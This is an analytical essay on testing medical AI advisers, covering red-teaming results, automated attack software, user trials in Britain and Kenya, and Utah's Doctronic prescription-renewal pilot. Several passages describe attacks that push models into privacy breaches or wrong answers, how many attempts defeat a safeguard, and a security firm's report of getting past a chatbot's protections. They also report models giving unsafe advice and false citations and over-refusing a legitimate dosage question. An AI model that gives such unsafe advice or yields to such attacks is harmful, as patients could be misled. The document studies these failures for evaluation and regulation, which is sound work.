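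Checking a repair can take more attempts than it might seem, especially if the attack rarely worked. Suppose an attack on the painkiller adviser worked one time in 20, and after the repair it fails 20 times in a row. If the repair had done nothing, there would still be a 36% chance of this result. Testers would need 59 failures in a row to bring that chance below 5%, but only five if the attack had originally worked half the time.

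Repeating the original attack also tests only that one wording, so a filter that blocks a particular phrase will pass. The testers should write new versions of the attack, preferably without knowing how the supplier fixed the problem.

They also need to rerun the ordinary performance test. DLA Piper warns that heavy restrictions can leave a chatbot with little but stock answers. In Chang and colleagues' exercise, for example, one tester asked GPT-4 about the dose of an antidepressant for a 92-year-old woman, and the model declined to help. If a repair makes the painkiller adviser refuse every question about dosage, it will block the attacks but also stop the product from doing its job.

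Later updates can undo a repair. DLA Piper has seen protections weaken after clients changed a component that seemed unrelated, such as the model that summarises text. It advises clients to retest at regular intervals, whether or not engineers expect a change to matter.

Organisers published specific examples of harmful behaviour in only three of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, while one team released all 38,961 of its attacks. Publishing these examples helps other testers, but it also helps attackers if the attacks still work, and developers can train future models on the published cases. It seems reasonable to give the supplier and regulator the full report immediately, and to give the public a description of each fault after it is repaired. Customers who have already received dangerous advice should hear about the fault sooner.

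### The Stanford exercise

Chang and colleagues' exercise at Stanford University produced 376 prompts, which the researchers ran once on each of four versions of ChatGPT. Six medical students checked the answers for unsafe advice, breaches of privacy, false statements and bias. Two of them judged each answer, and a third settled disagreements.

| Version | Date tested | Inappropriate responses |
|---|---|---|
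| GPT-3.5 | November–December 2023 | 25.8% |
| GPT-4 | November–December 2023 | 16.5% |
| GPT-4 with internet access | November–December 2023 | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o | September 2024 | 20.4% |

Of the 1,504 responses, 303 (20.1%) were inappropriate, but only 71 (4.7%) had a safety problem. The rest had other faults, such as a false citation. The participants wrote their prompts to expose weaknesses, so neither percentage is an estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

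The descriptions of the faults are more useful than the percentages. The models could often state a rule but didn't apply it. They answered no when asked whether it was acceptable to leave a patient's health information in a public place, but they would draft a letter that included a diagnosis and was meant to be left in an office lobby. Some of the articles they cited were real but had nothing to do with the claim. A licensing exam would miss both faults, because it tests whether a model can state a rule and rarely requires sources.

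The researchers also found 81 prompts that GPT-3.5 handled acceptably but at least one newer version did not. They present this as a reason to keep testing new models. It is weaker evidence that the newer models had new faults, because each version had only one try at each prompt. If every newer version had a 10% chance of failing on each of the 279 prompts that GPT-3.5 passed, about 76 of those prompts would produce at least one failure by chance.

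### Automated medical red-teaming

Pan, Jian and colleagues built software called DAS ("dynamic, automatic and systematic") and used it to test 16 models, including GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (*Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, 2025). The model versions dated from August 2024 to June 2025.

The best-known result comes from a test that used only exam questions the model had already answered correctly. Software then altered each question in up to five rounds, choosing each change based on the model's previous answers, and stopped when the model answered incorrectly. A typical model failed on about 94% of the questions. The most resistant model, o4-mini, failed on 69%.

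The 94% doesn't mean that nearly all of these models' medical advice is wrong. Some alterations added misleading opinions or irrelevant details, as real patients do. Others reversed the question or lengthened the list of answers, which Pan and colleagues rate as clinically implausible. Physicians who checked the altered questions judged 14% of those with lengthened lists invalid.

A second experiment is closer to real advice. The software rewrote each of 192 open-ended HealthBench cases once, trying to make a model fail a marking criterion it had previously met. The six best models failed the targeted criterion in 76% of cases on average. GPT-4.1 graded the replies, and in a separate check of 197 items it agreed with physicians 95.9% of the time. This result is harder to dismiss, but each attack targeted only one criterion, so the reply may still have been good in other respects.

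Pan and colleagues first tested privacy without any attack, making 81 requests that a model could not fulfil without breaching American or European privacy rules. The 15 models tested fulfilled 86% of them. GPT-4o judged the responses and agreed with physicians on 93% of a sample. Telling the models to follow privacy law reduced the failure rate to 67%. The software then adapted its requests to the ten models that had responded best to this instruction, and their failure rate rose from at most about 55% to 91%.

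To test for bias, the software edited a case by adding a sentence that appealed to habit, authority or a recent experience. This changed the models' recommendations 81% of the time, while changes to the patient's identity, language or emotional tone each did so about 24% of the time. Many of the cases had no agreed right answer, so a changed recommendation wasn't necessarily worse.

For false statements, the researchers used 131 prompts from the Stanford exercise that the older GPT models had always failed. They report an average failure rate of 74%, but also give rates of 62.6% for closed models and 72.5% for open ones, which average 67%. The researchers used Rogan and Gladen's formula to correct for the grader's mistakes, which probably explains the higher figure. With this grader's error rates, the formula turns 67% into about 74%.

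The tests cost roughly $33 to $42 per model in software fees, which makes it practical to repeat them after every update. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that developers could learn to resist these attacks, so a regulator would need to keep adding new ones.

### A comparison of eleven models

*A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (Feier, Kocaman and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 690 scenarios written by three clinicians. Some scenarios used misleading wording, left out facts or changed the patient's background. Each answer was scored from 0 to 1, so the results are average scores, not failure rates.

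| Model | Average score | Worst score |
|---|---|---|
| X-BAI | 0.984 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5 | 0.979 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.973 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.948 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.791 | 0.00 |

Claude Opus 4.1 did better than GPT-4o on average but completely failed at least one scenario. Feier and colleagues argue that the worst scores and their spread are more informative about safety than the average. I agree that a regulator should read every answer that scored zero, but the worst score is a poor basis for ranking models because one unlucky answer or grading mistake out of 690 could change it.

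GPT-5 graded the answers first, although it was also one of the models being tested and ranked second. People then checked 10% of the answers, including all those from high-risk scenarios. Most of their corrections were to safety-critical cases such as suicidal thoughts, chest pain and drug interactions. GPT-5 had given too much credit to replies that sounded kind but left out an essential step. Distressed customers are the most likely to receive such replies, so software alone shouldn't grade these conversations. All the researchers work for John Snow Labs, a healthcare AI company, so an independent replication would make the rankings more convincing.

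### How effort changes the success rate

Red teams often summarise their findings as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the failure sought. What this number says about risk depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. If each attempt has an independent chance *q* of working, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts works is

1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ

| Attempts | *q* = 1% | *q* = 0.1% |
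|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |

An attack with a 1% chance of working on each attempt has about a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 attempts, which software can make in a few minutes. If a repair cuts the chance to 0.1%, the attacker needs ten times as many attempts. That might discourage a customer who types each message by hand, but probably not a person with a script. The pharmacy could also lock an account after five suspicious requests, which would limit the original attack's chance of working to about 5% per account. An attacker with 20 accounts could still make 100 attempts and have about a 63% chance of success.

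Attempts are rarely independent. Suppose one wording in 100 always works and the other 99 never do. The average success rate is 1%, but repeating one randomly chosen wording 100 times has only a 1% chance of success, while trying all 100 wordings is certain to succeed. A person or program that learns from each refusal may need far fewer attempts than the formula suggests.

The reported failure rate also depends on how successes are counted. DAS recorded a success if any of five rounds worked, and by that rule o4-mini failed on 69% of questions. If the rounds had been independent and equally effective, each would have worked 21% of the time, so reporting the result per round would have given the same model a failure rate less than a third as high.

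### Comparing results from different exercises

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that attack success rates often don't support conclusions about which system is safer or which attack is stronger. Many comparisons use the same name for different quantities, or rely on measurements that don't capture what they are supposed to. The medical studies illustrate the problem well because they all included GPT-4o.

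| Exercise | Cases | Attempts per case | What counts as failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | Realistic prompts meant to expose faults | 1 | Any of four kinds of fault | 20.4% for GPT-4o |
| Pan and colleagues, exam questions | Questions first answered correctly | Up to 5 | Wrong answer to the altered question | 86.7% for closed models |
| Pan and colleagues, privacy | Requests that would breach privacy rules | 1 | Improper disclosure | 86% for all 15 models |
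| Feier and colleagues | Clinical scenarios, some of them altered | 1 | No pass mark | Average score of 0.948 for GPT-4o |

GPT-4o looks good in the last row and bad in the second. These results don't contradict each other, because the researchers gave the model different tasks and counted different outcomes.

Comparisons within one exercise are safer but can still mislead. Pan and colleagues tested each model on exam questions it had answered correctly, so weaker models probably faced easier questions. A fair comparison would use the same cases, number of attempts and grader for every system, with each system's normal protections turned on. The testers would also have to put equal effort into attacking each system, because otherwise they would probably find more failures in the one they knew best.

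For these reasons, a regulator shouldn't simply require an attack success rate below 5%. It could instead require the supplier to repair every critical fault that a named team finds in 200 hours of testing with ordinary customer access. Meeting this requirement wouldn't prove the system is safe, but everyone could see how much effort went into finding faults.

### Is red-teaming just for show?

Feffer and colleagues argue that red-teaming can become "security theater", which reassures people without protecting them. When almost any test counts as red-teaming, a company can claim to have done it. A US executive order, since revoked, mentioned red-teaming eight times but didn't specify who should take part or how developers should handle the findings.

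*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticizes current exercises for focusing too narrowly on technical faults in models. It argues that red teams, a practice that developed from military war games, should also ask whether a proposed solution suits the problem. By that standard, a team that spent a month attacking the painkiller adviser's filters but never asked whether a chatbot should discuss codeine at all would have missed the more important issue.

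Still, red teams find faults that suppliers can repair. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, a systematic review, reports that seven of its studies used red-teaming and describes it as particularly useful for discovering new kinds of failure. In the Stanford exercise, no response to a made-up patient note containing personal details warned the user against giving such information to a public chatbot. The pharmacy could add that warning in an afternoon. The single instruction that Pan and colleagues added cut privacy failures by 20 percentage points, although it failed against a determined attack.

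There is much stronger evidence that red teams find faults than that the repairs last. I think it is fair to call an exercise theatre when its findings cannot change or delay the product, and an outsider can check whether they can. Feffer and colleagues list questions for organisers, including how much risk is acceptable, who is responsible for repairs and how anyone will know whether the repairs worked. A regulator could ask the pharmacy to answer these in writing before testing starts, and to name the findings that would postpone the launch. The regulator would have to ask early, because DLA Piper reports that many companies leave testing until late in development or even after launch, when repairs cost more.

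## Trials with people who need advice

In most of the tests described so far, experts or software wrote the questions and judged the answers. A pharmacy customer must do both herself. She chooses which facts to mention, works out what the reply means for her, and decides whether to follow it.

Something goes wrong for some customers at each step. Suppose 80% of customers on warfarin tell the painkiller adviser about it, and the adviser then gives the right advice 95% of the time. If 85% of those who get the right advice understand it, and 90% of those who understand it act on it, then only 58% of customers on warfarin end up following the right advice (0.80 × 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.90). The adviser would still score 95% in a test that supplied all the facts.

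Doctors ask questions to fill in missing facts. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that most tests begin after someone has already turned a patient's complaint into a proper case. It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis doctors reached from the referral letter and the patient's own account matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

### The Oxford study

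In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues measured how much goes wrong between a system and its users. They had released an earlier version of the paper in April 2025.

Three doctors wrote ten everyday medical scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen those answers, listed the conditions a patient should consider. The scenarios included irrelevant details, so participants had to pick out the relevant ones.

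Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in Britain worked through one or two scenarios each. The researchers randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the web before answering) or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Participants chose a level of care and named the conditions behind their choice. Each group gave 600 responses.

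The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, and searched the participants' conversations for relevant conditions.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, working alone | Mentioned one when talking to a participant | Chose the right level of care, working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

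Participants who used these models named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of responses and chose the right level of care in at most 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

The gap between 95% and 34.5% probably exaggerates the problem. A response counted as correct if it named any condition on the doctors' list, with no penalty for wrong guesses, so a model that lists several conditions has an advantage over a person who writes down one. The gap is smaller for level of care, where listing several answers isn't an issue. The models alone chose correctly 56% of the time, and people using them did so about 43% of the time. Even participants who followed the models perfectly would often have chosen the wrong service. With 600 responses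 per group, the trial could also easily have missed a true benefit of five percentage points.

On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, 26 points below their score when working alone. Participants then left it out of their answers about half the time. The researchers read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with an incomplete description of the symptoms. In seven of those, the participant supplied more later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and one deliberately held back information to test the model.

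Participants also had trouble judging the suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final lists, 39% were correct, which is hardly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

The models also made mistakes of their own. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but only one was told to seek emergency care. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) prints part of the conversation with the other participant, who reported a terrible headache, a stiff neck and pain from light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended rest in a dark room. In another conversation, a model gave a British participant part of an American phone number and Australia's emergency number.

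Suppliers share responsibility with users for these failures. A supplier can make a system ask about missing symptoms, or state one clear recommendation before listing possibilities, and then test whether users make better decisions.

### Do newer models close the gap?

All three models are now well behind the best available. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether real users would benefit. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the trial with newer models and members of the public. Fraile Navarro and colleagues retested triage on several 2026 models, but without human users.

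NOHARM provides the closest evidence. It found that physicians often left out GPT-5.4's good recommendations, so advice still went unused with a newer model and more expert users.

Evidence also suggests that models still ask too few questions. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) gave eleven models patients' accounts in stages and checked at each stage whether the model took the right next step. When the right step was to ask for more information, the models did so only 33.5% of the time, even with a prompt designed to help. GPT-5.5 classified the replies, so some of the apparent errors may be grading mistakes.

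Until someone runs the trial, I can only guess that newer models will do better than GPT-4o once they have the relevant facts, but will improve less at getting those facts from people.

### Simulated users

Recruiting people takes time, so developers often have a second language model simulate the patient. Bean and colleagues tested this approach by repeating their experiment with GPT-4o in place of the participants. They gave it the scenario, told it to use everyday language and not to invent symptoms, and had it consult each of the three models. This produced 300 conversations.

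The simulated patients did better than the real ones, choosing the right level of care 57% of the time and naming a relevant condition 61% of the time. Their results were also far more uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did.

Simulated patients mostly didn't struggle with the same scenarios as real people, so a tester couldn't reliably correct for their higher scores. When simulated patients scored ten points higher on one scenario than on another, real participants scored only two or three points higher on the level of care, and the margins of error were wide. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the two groups' scores.

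Exam questions were no better as a substitute for trials with people. The researchers tested the models on 236 licensing exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition, but fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

The simulated patients probably succeeded partly because a language model describes symptoms in complete, orderly sentences that another language model handles easily. The risk of misleading results seems greatest when one model plays every part, as GPT-5.2 did in *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), where it was the triage adviser, the patient and the automated judge. The researchers also had people evaluate 40 cases, but first screened the conversations for gross malfunctions, a safeguard that a pharmacy's customers would not have.

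Simulated patients are still useful for finding faults cheaply. If the painkiller adviser fails with a cooperative simulated customer, the chain has no reason to try it on real ones yet. But passing such a test is only weak evidence that real customers will do well with it.

### An assistant for clinicians in Nairobi

Better decisions don't necessarily make people healthier, and measuring health requires real patients. Some of the best evidence on this comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya, although its system, AI Consult, advises clinicians rather than patients. The system, which ran on GPT-4o, checks a clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician has to acknowledge a red warning but can overrule it.

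In January 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits over the next eleven weeks. Independent physicians graded the notes from 5,666 of these visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. From March onwards, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

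In the first weeks, the clinicians had ignored many warnings, and 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red warning, whether or not the clinician could see it. Penda then coached the clinicians and showed them how they compared with colleagues. The rate fell to 20% among those with the tool but stayed at 40% among the others. Treatment errors were only 4% lower with the tool in the first month, a difference that could have been chance. Penda had also made the tool faster and revised its prompts, so coaching may not explain the whole improvement. A licence based on the later result would need to cover both the tool and how clinics introduce it.

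Some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care, because the physicians who reviewed the visits saw only the written record, and AI Consult encouraged clinicians to write more. Pairs of reviewers also agreed only modestly on whether a visit contained an error. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

The effect on health was much less clear. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. The published reductions imply that physicians found treatment errors in roughly half of visits, yet about 96% of the patients who answered felt better. Many minor illnesses clear up whatever the clinician does. Patients also may not notice poor treatment, since those who got inappropriate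 medicines were less likely to look for care elsewhere.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, larger trial of health outcomes in the same network. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without AI Consult. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, or a missed diagnosis.

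Expert reviewers again preferred the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans. But treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, with a 95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw result favored the control group and the adjusted result favored the AI group, probably because the two groups' patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. Neither result shows that AI Consult improved patients' health.

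The tool might have had a larger effect if clinicians had followed it more often. Experts judged 92% of a sample of 1,000 red warnings to be safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 195 of those cases, and the experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716. The earlier study, which ended four days before enrolment began, may also have reduced the difference between the groups, because some clinicians in the control group had probably used AI Consult and learned from it.

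### When patients use the system themselves

Trials of patient-facing systems have so far kept professionals available to step in. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE, which runs on Gemini 2.5, with 100 patients at a Boston clinic. AMIE interviewed each patient up to five days before an urgent appointment and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it.

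Supervisors did not have to stop any of the 100 conversations, although they stepped in three times to clarify or correct something. By the earlier formula, that result is compatible with a true stop rate of up to 3%. The patients were also a selected group. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnancy, mental health complaints and anyone who could only use a phone.

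AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases, and its first choice was right in 56%. However, the patients' doctors received AMIE's list before the appointment, and about half of the final diagnoses had no test to confirm them. AMIE may therefore have influenced some of the diagnoses that the researchers used to score it. Reviewers rated AMIE's treatment plans as safe as the doctors', but less practical and less cost-effective. The study had no control group, so it can't show whether using AMIE helped patients.

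*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with 2,069 patients. A chatbot called PreA took the patient's history and wrote a report for the specialist, which cut the average consultation from 4.4 minutes to 3.1. Specialists also rated the coordination of care much higher. These are useful results for a busy hospital, but they don't show that patients recovered faster or that specialists missed nothing in the shorter visits.

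*Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* describes another trial, in which an audio chatbot answered outpatients' questions and alerted a nurse whenever it detected uncertainty. The chatbot failed to flag six of the 40 responses that reviewers later judged uncertain or potentially harmful. A regulator that relies on human supervision should therefore test whether the supervisor sees the dangerous cases.

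The search for these examples covered only medical trials, so comparable ones may exist for legal or financial advice. Researchers could adapt the Oxford design quite easily. They could give tenants an eviction notice and see whether those with a chatbot respond to it correctly and on time more often than those using the court's website. They could also check whether savers choose a suitable pension withdrawal, but the effect on their finances might take decades to appear.

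### What randomisation can and can't establish

People who choose to ask a chatbot may be younger, less ill or more confident than those who call a doctor, so comparing the two groups is a poor way to measure the chatbot's effect. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average. If their outcomes then differ by more than chance would explain, the chatbot probably caused the difference.

That conclusion applies only to the comparison the researchers chose. *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials* warns that many trials compare an engaging chatbot with something much duller, such as minimal educational material. Patients may then do better with the chatbot because they paid more attention to it or expected more from it. The Oxford control group is a better model for licensing because it shows what people would do without the product.

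Acted scenarios leave out much of what happens when someone is ill. A participant paid £2.25 to read about a headache isn't in pain or frightened, and can look back at a written list of symptoms. Real patients may notice less and explain it worse, but they know their own medical history and have more reason to take the answer seriously. The Oxford result could therefore be too optimistic or too pessimistic. Real patients can also change the subject. Two people had to leave the AMIE study partway through because they really wanted to discuss topics the study excluded, rather than the complaint on their booking.

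Trials with real patients avoid these problems but are usually too small to measure rare harms. Agweyu and colleagues planned their trial of AI Consult to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. Detecting a modest difference in deaths or hospital admissions could take more than 100,000 patients. Agweyu and colleagues call AI Consult safe in their summary, but a better guide for a regulator is their caution elsewhere that the lack of a difference isn't evidence of equal safety.

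Trials are also slow compared with software updates. The Oxford study appeared 16 months after its last participant finished, and the second Penda trial took 11 months. Even during the AMIE study, the researchers switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 conversations because of delays. They expected little loss of quality, but the results combine two versions of the system.

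### Testing in stages

Bean and colleagues suggest starting with scenarios and moving to more realistic conditions once a system succeeds at those. The pharmacy chain could begin with simulated customers, then pay members of the public to use the adviser on written cases. After that, a pharmacist could watch it talk to real customers, as the physicians did with AMIE. A randomised trial would come last, and only for claims that the adviser improves decisions or health.

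Penda's studies suggest silent testing as another useful stage. Penda ran AI Consult in the background for clinicians in the comparison group and recorded its warnings without showing them to anyone. This shows what a system would have advised in real cases without exposing patients to it. In one case, the hidden warnings recommended closer checks on a young adult with chest pain who later died. Silent testing can't show whether the clinician would have heeded them, so it doesn't replace a trial with users.

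The early stages of a trial with real patients can also include a planned pause. Brodeur and colleagues paused after ten patients to review every conversation. *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols* (Kuria, Kamau and colleagues, 2026) describes a supervised test of another Kenyan system in two public hospitals, using DECIDE-AI, a published framework for early clinical evaluation.

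Repeating the earlier stages after an update need not be slow or expensive. The Oxford researchers collected all their data in eight weeks and paid participants less than £3,000 in total. Most of the delay came after data collection, and a regulator could see the results long before a journal publishes them. A supplier could keep a panel of participants ready and test every major version against the same control condition, using new scenarios each time.

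Finding harms too rare to appear in any of these stages would require continued measurement after launch. The regulator would also need to decide in advance which changes to a product require repeating an earlier stage. Replacing the model should probably require another test with paid participants, while correcting one line of the drug interaction sheet might only require rerunning the fixed cases.

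## Utah's supervised pilot of AI prescription renewals

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to ask an AI system to renew their prescriptions. The system, built by Doctronic, interviews the patient and either recommends a renewal or passes the request to a doctor. In the first phase, a doctor must approve every renewal. If the system does well enough, the state can let it send renewals straight to a pharmacy. Utah has published much of the paperwork, so readers can compare the evidence with the state's decisions.

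### The application

Doctronic runs a free health chatbot for the public and sells video visits with physicians for $39. It applied to Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The office, which the state legislature created in 2024, can temporarily relax rules for AI products. For a medical product, the Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses Utah's doctors, must also agree.

Doctronic argued that renewing a prescription is usually routine, and that patients who run out of medicine while waiting for a doctor come to harm. As evidence of its AI's quality, the company cited a study in which it compared the system's conclusions with those of board-certified clinicians in 500 urgent-care video and chat appointments. The system's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and the treatment plans aligned in 99.2%. Doctronic also reported that the system had made no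 "clinical hallucinations", and that experts who reviewed the cases where the diagnoses differed judged the AI's better in 36.1% of them.

Both of Doctronic's chief executives co-wrote the study. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), the company released it in July 2025, and the data impressed Utah's Department of Commerce, which includes the AI office.

### What the concordance study leaves unproved

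Concordance is the share of cases in which the system and a human professional reach the same decision. Both can make the same mistake, so concordance doesn't measure how often they are right. It also means little unless we know how often two clinicians would agree on the same patients.

Diagnoses differed in about 95 of the 500 cases, but treatment plans differed in only four. So in at least 91 cases the system and the clinician disagreed on the diagnosis but chose compatible treatments. That may be sensible, since rest and fluids suit many minor infections. But it suggests that high treatment concordance is easy to achieve in urgent care, and that it provides little evidence about cases where the treatment depends on the diagnosis.

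Renewing a prescription is also a different task from urgent care, where a clinician works out what is causing a new problem. The study didn't test what a renewal requires, which is noticing when a drug that suited the patient last year no longer does, perhaps because her kidneys are weaker or another doctor has added a medicine that interacts with it.

The more dangerous of two systems can have the higher concordance with physicians. Suppose 1,000 patients ask for renewals and 50 of them should not get one without seeing a doctor. A system that approves everybody agrees with a careful physician 95% of the time and misses all 50. A second system catches 40 of the 50 but also sends 80 patients to a doctor unnecessarily. It is much safer but agrees with the physician only 91% of the time. A regulator therefore needs separate concordance rates for approvals and refusals, which Utah asked for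 in its agreement.

### How a renewal works

Utah published its contract with Doctronic as the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite the word "draft", the parties signed it on 23 and 24 October 2025, for 12 months. During that time, the licensing division agrees not to act against Doctronic for practising without a licence, as long as the company follows its own safety plan. The contract covers only renewals, and patients keep their right to sue.

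A patient first proves her identity through an outside service and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. Software reads the drug and dose, then checks them against Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed medicines. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the request goes to a physician. Otherwise, the system asks what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and laboratory tests. It then applies clinical guidelines and either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case. The patient or the pharmacist can ask for a physician at any point.

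The system can't start a new prescription, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. It may renew only drugs on an agreed formulary, a list of about 190 common medicines. Several Utah doctors and pharmacists reviewed the formulary before launch, and the company removed the drugs the reviewers thought too risky.

Physicians' supervision then decreases in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | Physician review | Main measures |
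|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy | Approval rate, agreement with physicians, successful transmission |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | The same, plus how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | The same, plus patient satisfaction and speed |

The risk to patients changes most in phase 2, because a physician may discover a bad renewal only after the patient has collected it. In phase 3, most bad renewals would never reach a reviewer. If the system handled 1,000 renewals a month and ten were unsafe, a 5% sample would have about a 40% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample about a 65% chance. Sampling at this level can detect a system that is getting much worse, but patients need some other protection against rare errors, such as an alert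 pharmacist.

### 250 patients, or 250 for each kind of drug

Press reports in January described a stricter first phase than the one in the signed agreement. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reported that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each medication class. The agreement refers only to the first 250 patients.

The per-class rule now applies because the state later changed the contract. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the pilot could previously advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but each medication group now advances separately after 250 prescriptions in that group. The office must still approve each move to phase 2. The FAQ gives no date for the amendment, so the January reports may have described an understanding that the parties hadn't yet put into the contract.

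The change improves the test considerably. Under the original rule, the first 250 patients might have included dozens taking blood-pressure tablets and hardly any taking blood thinners, yet both kinds of drug would have moved to phase 2 together. The formulary has at least nine classes of drugs. If the office means those classes, physicians will review at least 2,250 prescriptions before all the drugs have moved to phase 2.

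Even so, 250 is a small number for a safety claim. 250 clean cases only rule out a failure rate above 1.2%, while 1,250 rule out a rate above 0.24%. The amended rule also counts prescriptions instead of patients. Doctronic's co-chief executive Matt Pavelle says many patients return almost immediately for a second or third renewal. Renewals for the same person aren't independent cases, so 250 prescriptions are weaker evidence than 250 patients would be.

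Reports also differ on how many phase 2 cases will be reviewed. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company plans to check only 10% of them. The signed agreement requires a physician to review all of them afterwards, and the office's list of contract changes doesn't include any reduction, so the full review still applies on the published terms.

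### Measures without pass marks

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure but sets no scores it must reach. For example, it includes a "physician concordance rate" but sets no minimum rate for leaving phase 1, and it sets no maximum number of unsafe recommendations. In April 2026, state officials wrote that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before advancing, and that they could cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. Without numbers, neither the company nor the public can tell in advance what would count as missing a benchmark.

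Utah would have done better to set a provisional threshold in October 2025 and publish the reasons for any later change. A regulator that looks at the results before choosing the standard will find it hard not to choose one the system has already met. A provisional threshold would still have left some room for judgement, which was reasonable because nobody had run a pilot like this before and a figure chosen too early could have been badly wrong.

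The safety plan also contains no red-teaming. Doctronic promised identity checks, encryption, alerts for dangerous drug interactions, and a language model that would review every conversation. These protections are useful, but the plan didn't require anyone to try to defeat them.

The state's current application process includes red-teaming. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* sets out eight steps, from an informal conversation to signing a contract. Applicants submit a short proposal, then an extended one, typically 20 to 50 pages, which outside clinical and technical reviewers assess. Doctronic's published proposal is ten pages long, plus the drug list. At the sixth step, the applicant gives the office a working demonstration to test and red-team. If the product uses generative AI, the applicant must also hand over the test cases from its own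 red-teaming.

The process page is undated, and the office doesn't state when it added this step. The Doctronic agreement doesn't mention it, and when officials defended the pilot in April, they described only a review by medical professionals. The requirement therefore probably came after Doctronic's application, though the office could have tried to break a demonstration in 2025 without recording it in the contract.

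### The red-team dispute

In March 2026, two months after the launch, the security company Mindgard reported that it had red-teamed Doctronic's chatbot and that a hostile user could get past some of the chatbot's protections. The reply was that Mindgard had tested the public chatbot, which could not alter prescriptions.

This is a fair objection to any claim that Mindgard obtained drugs or changed somebody's dose. The renewal system has an identity check, a pharmacy record and a fixed list of drugs between the conversation and the pharmacy. Ordinary software can enforce the list even if someone manipulates the language model's output. The contract likewise excludes Doctronic's other services.

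The renewal system may still have been vulnerable to the same attacks. If both products use the same model or similar instructions, a weakness in one is a good reason to look for it in the other. An attacker could also cause harm without altering a prescription, by getting the system to overlook a warning sign or approve a renewal that it should escalate.

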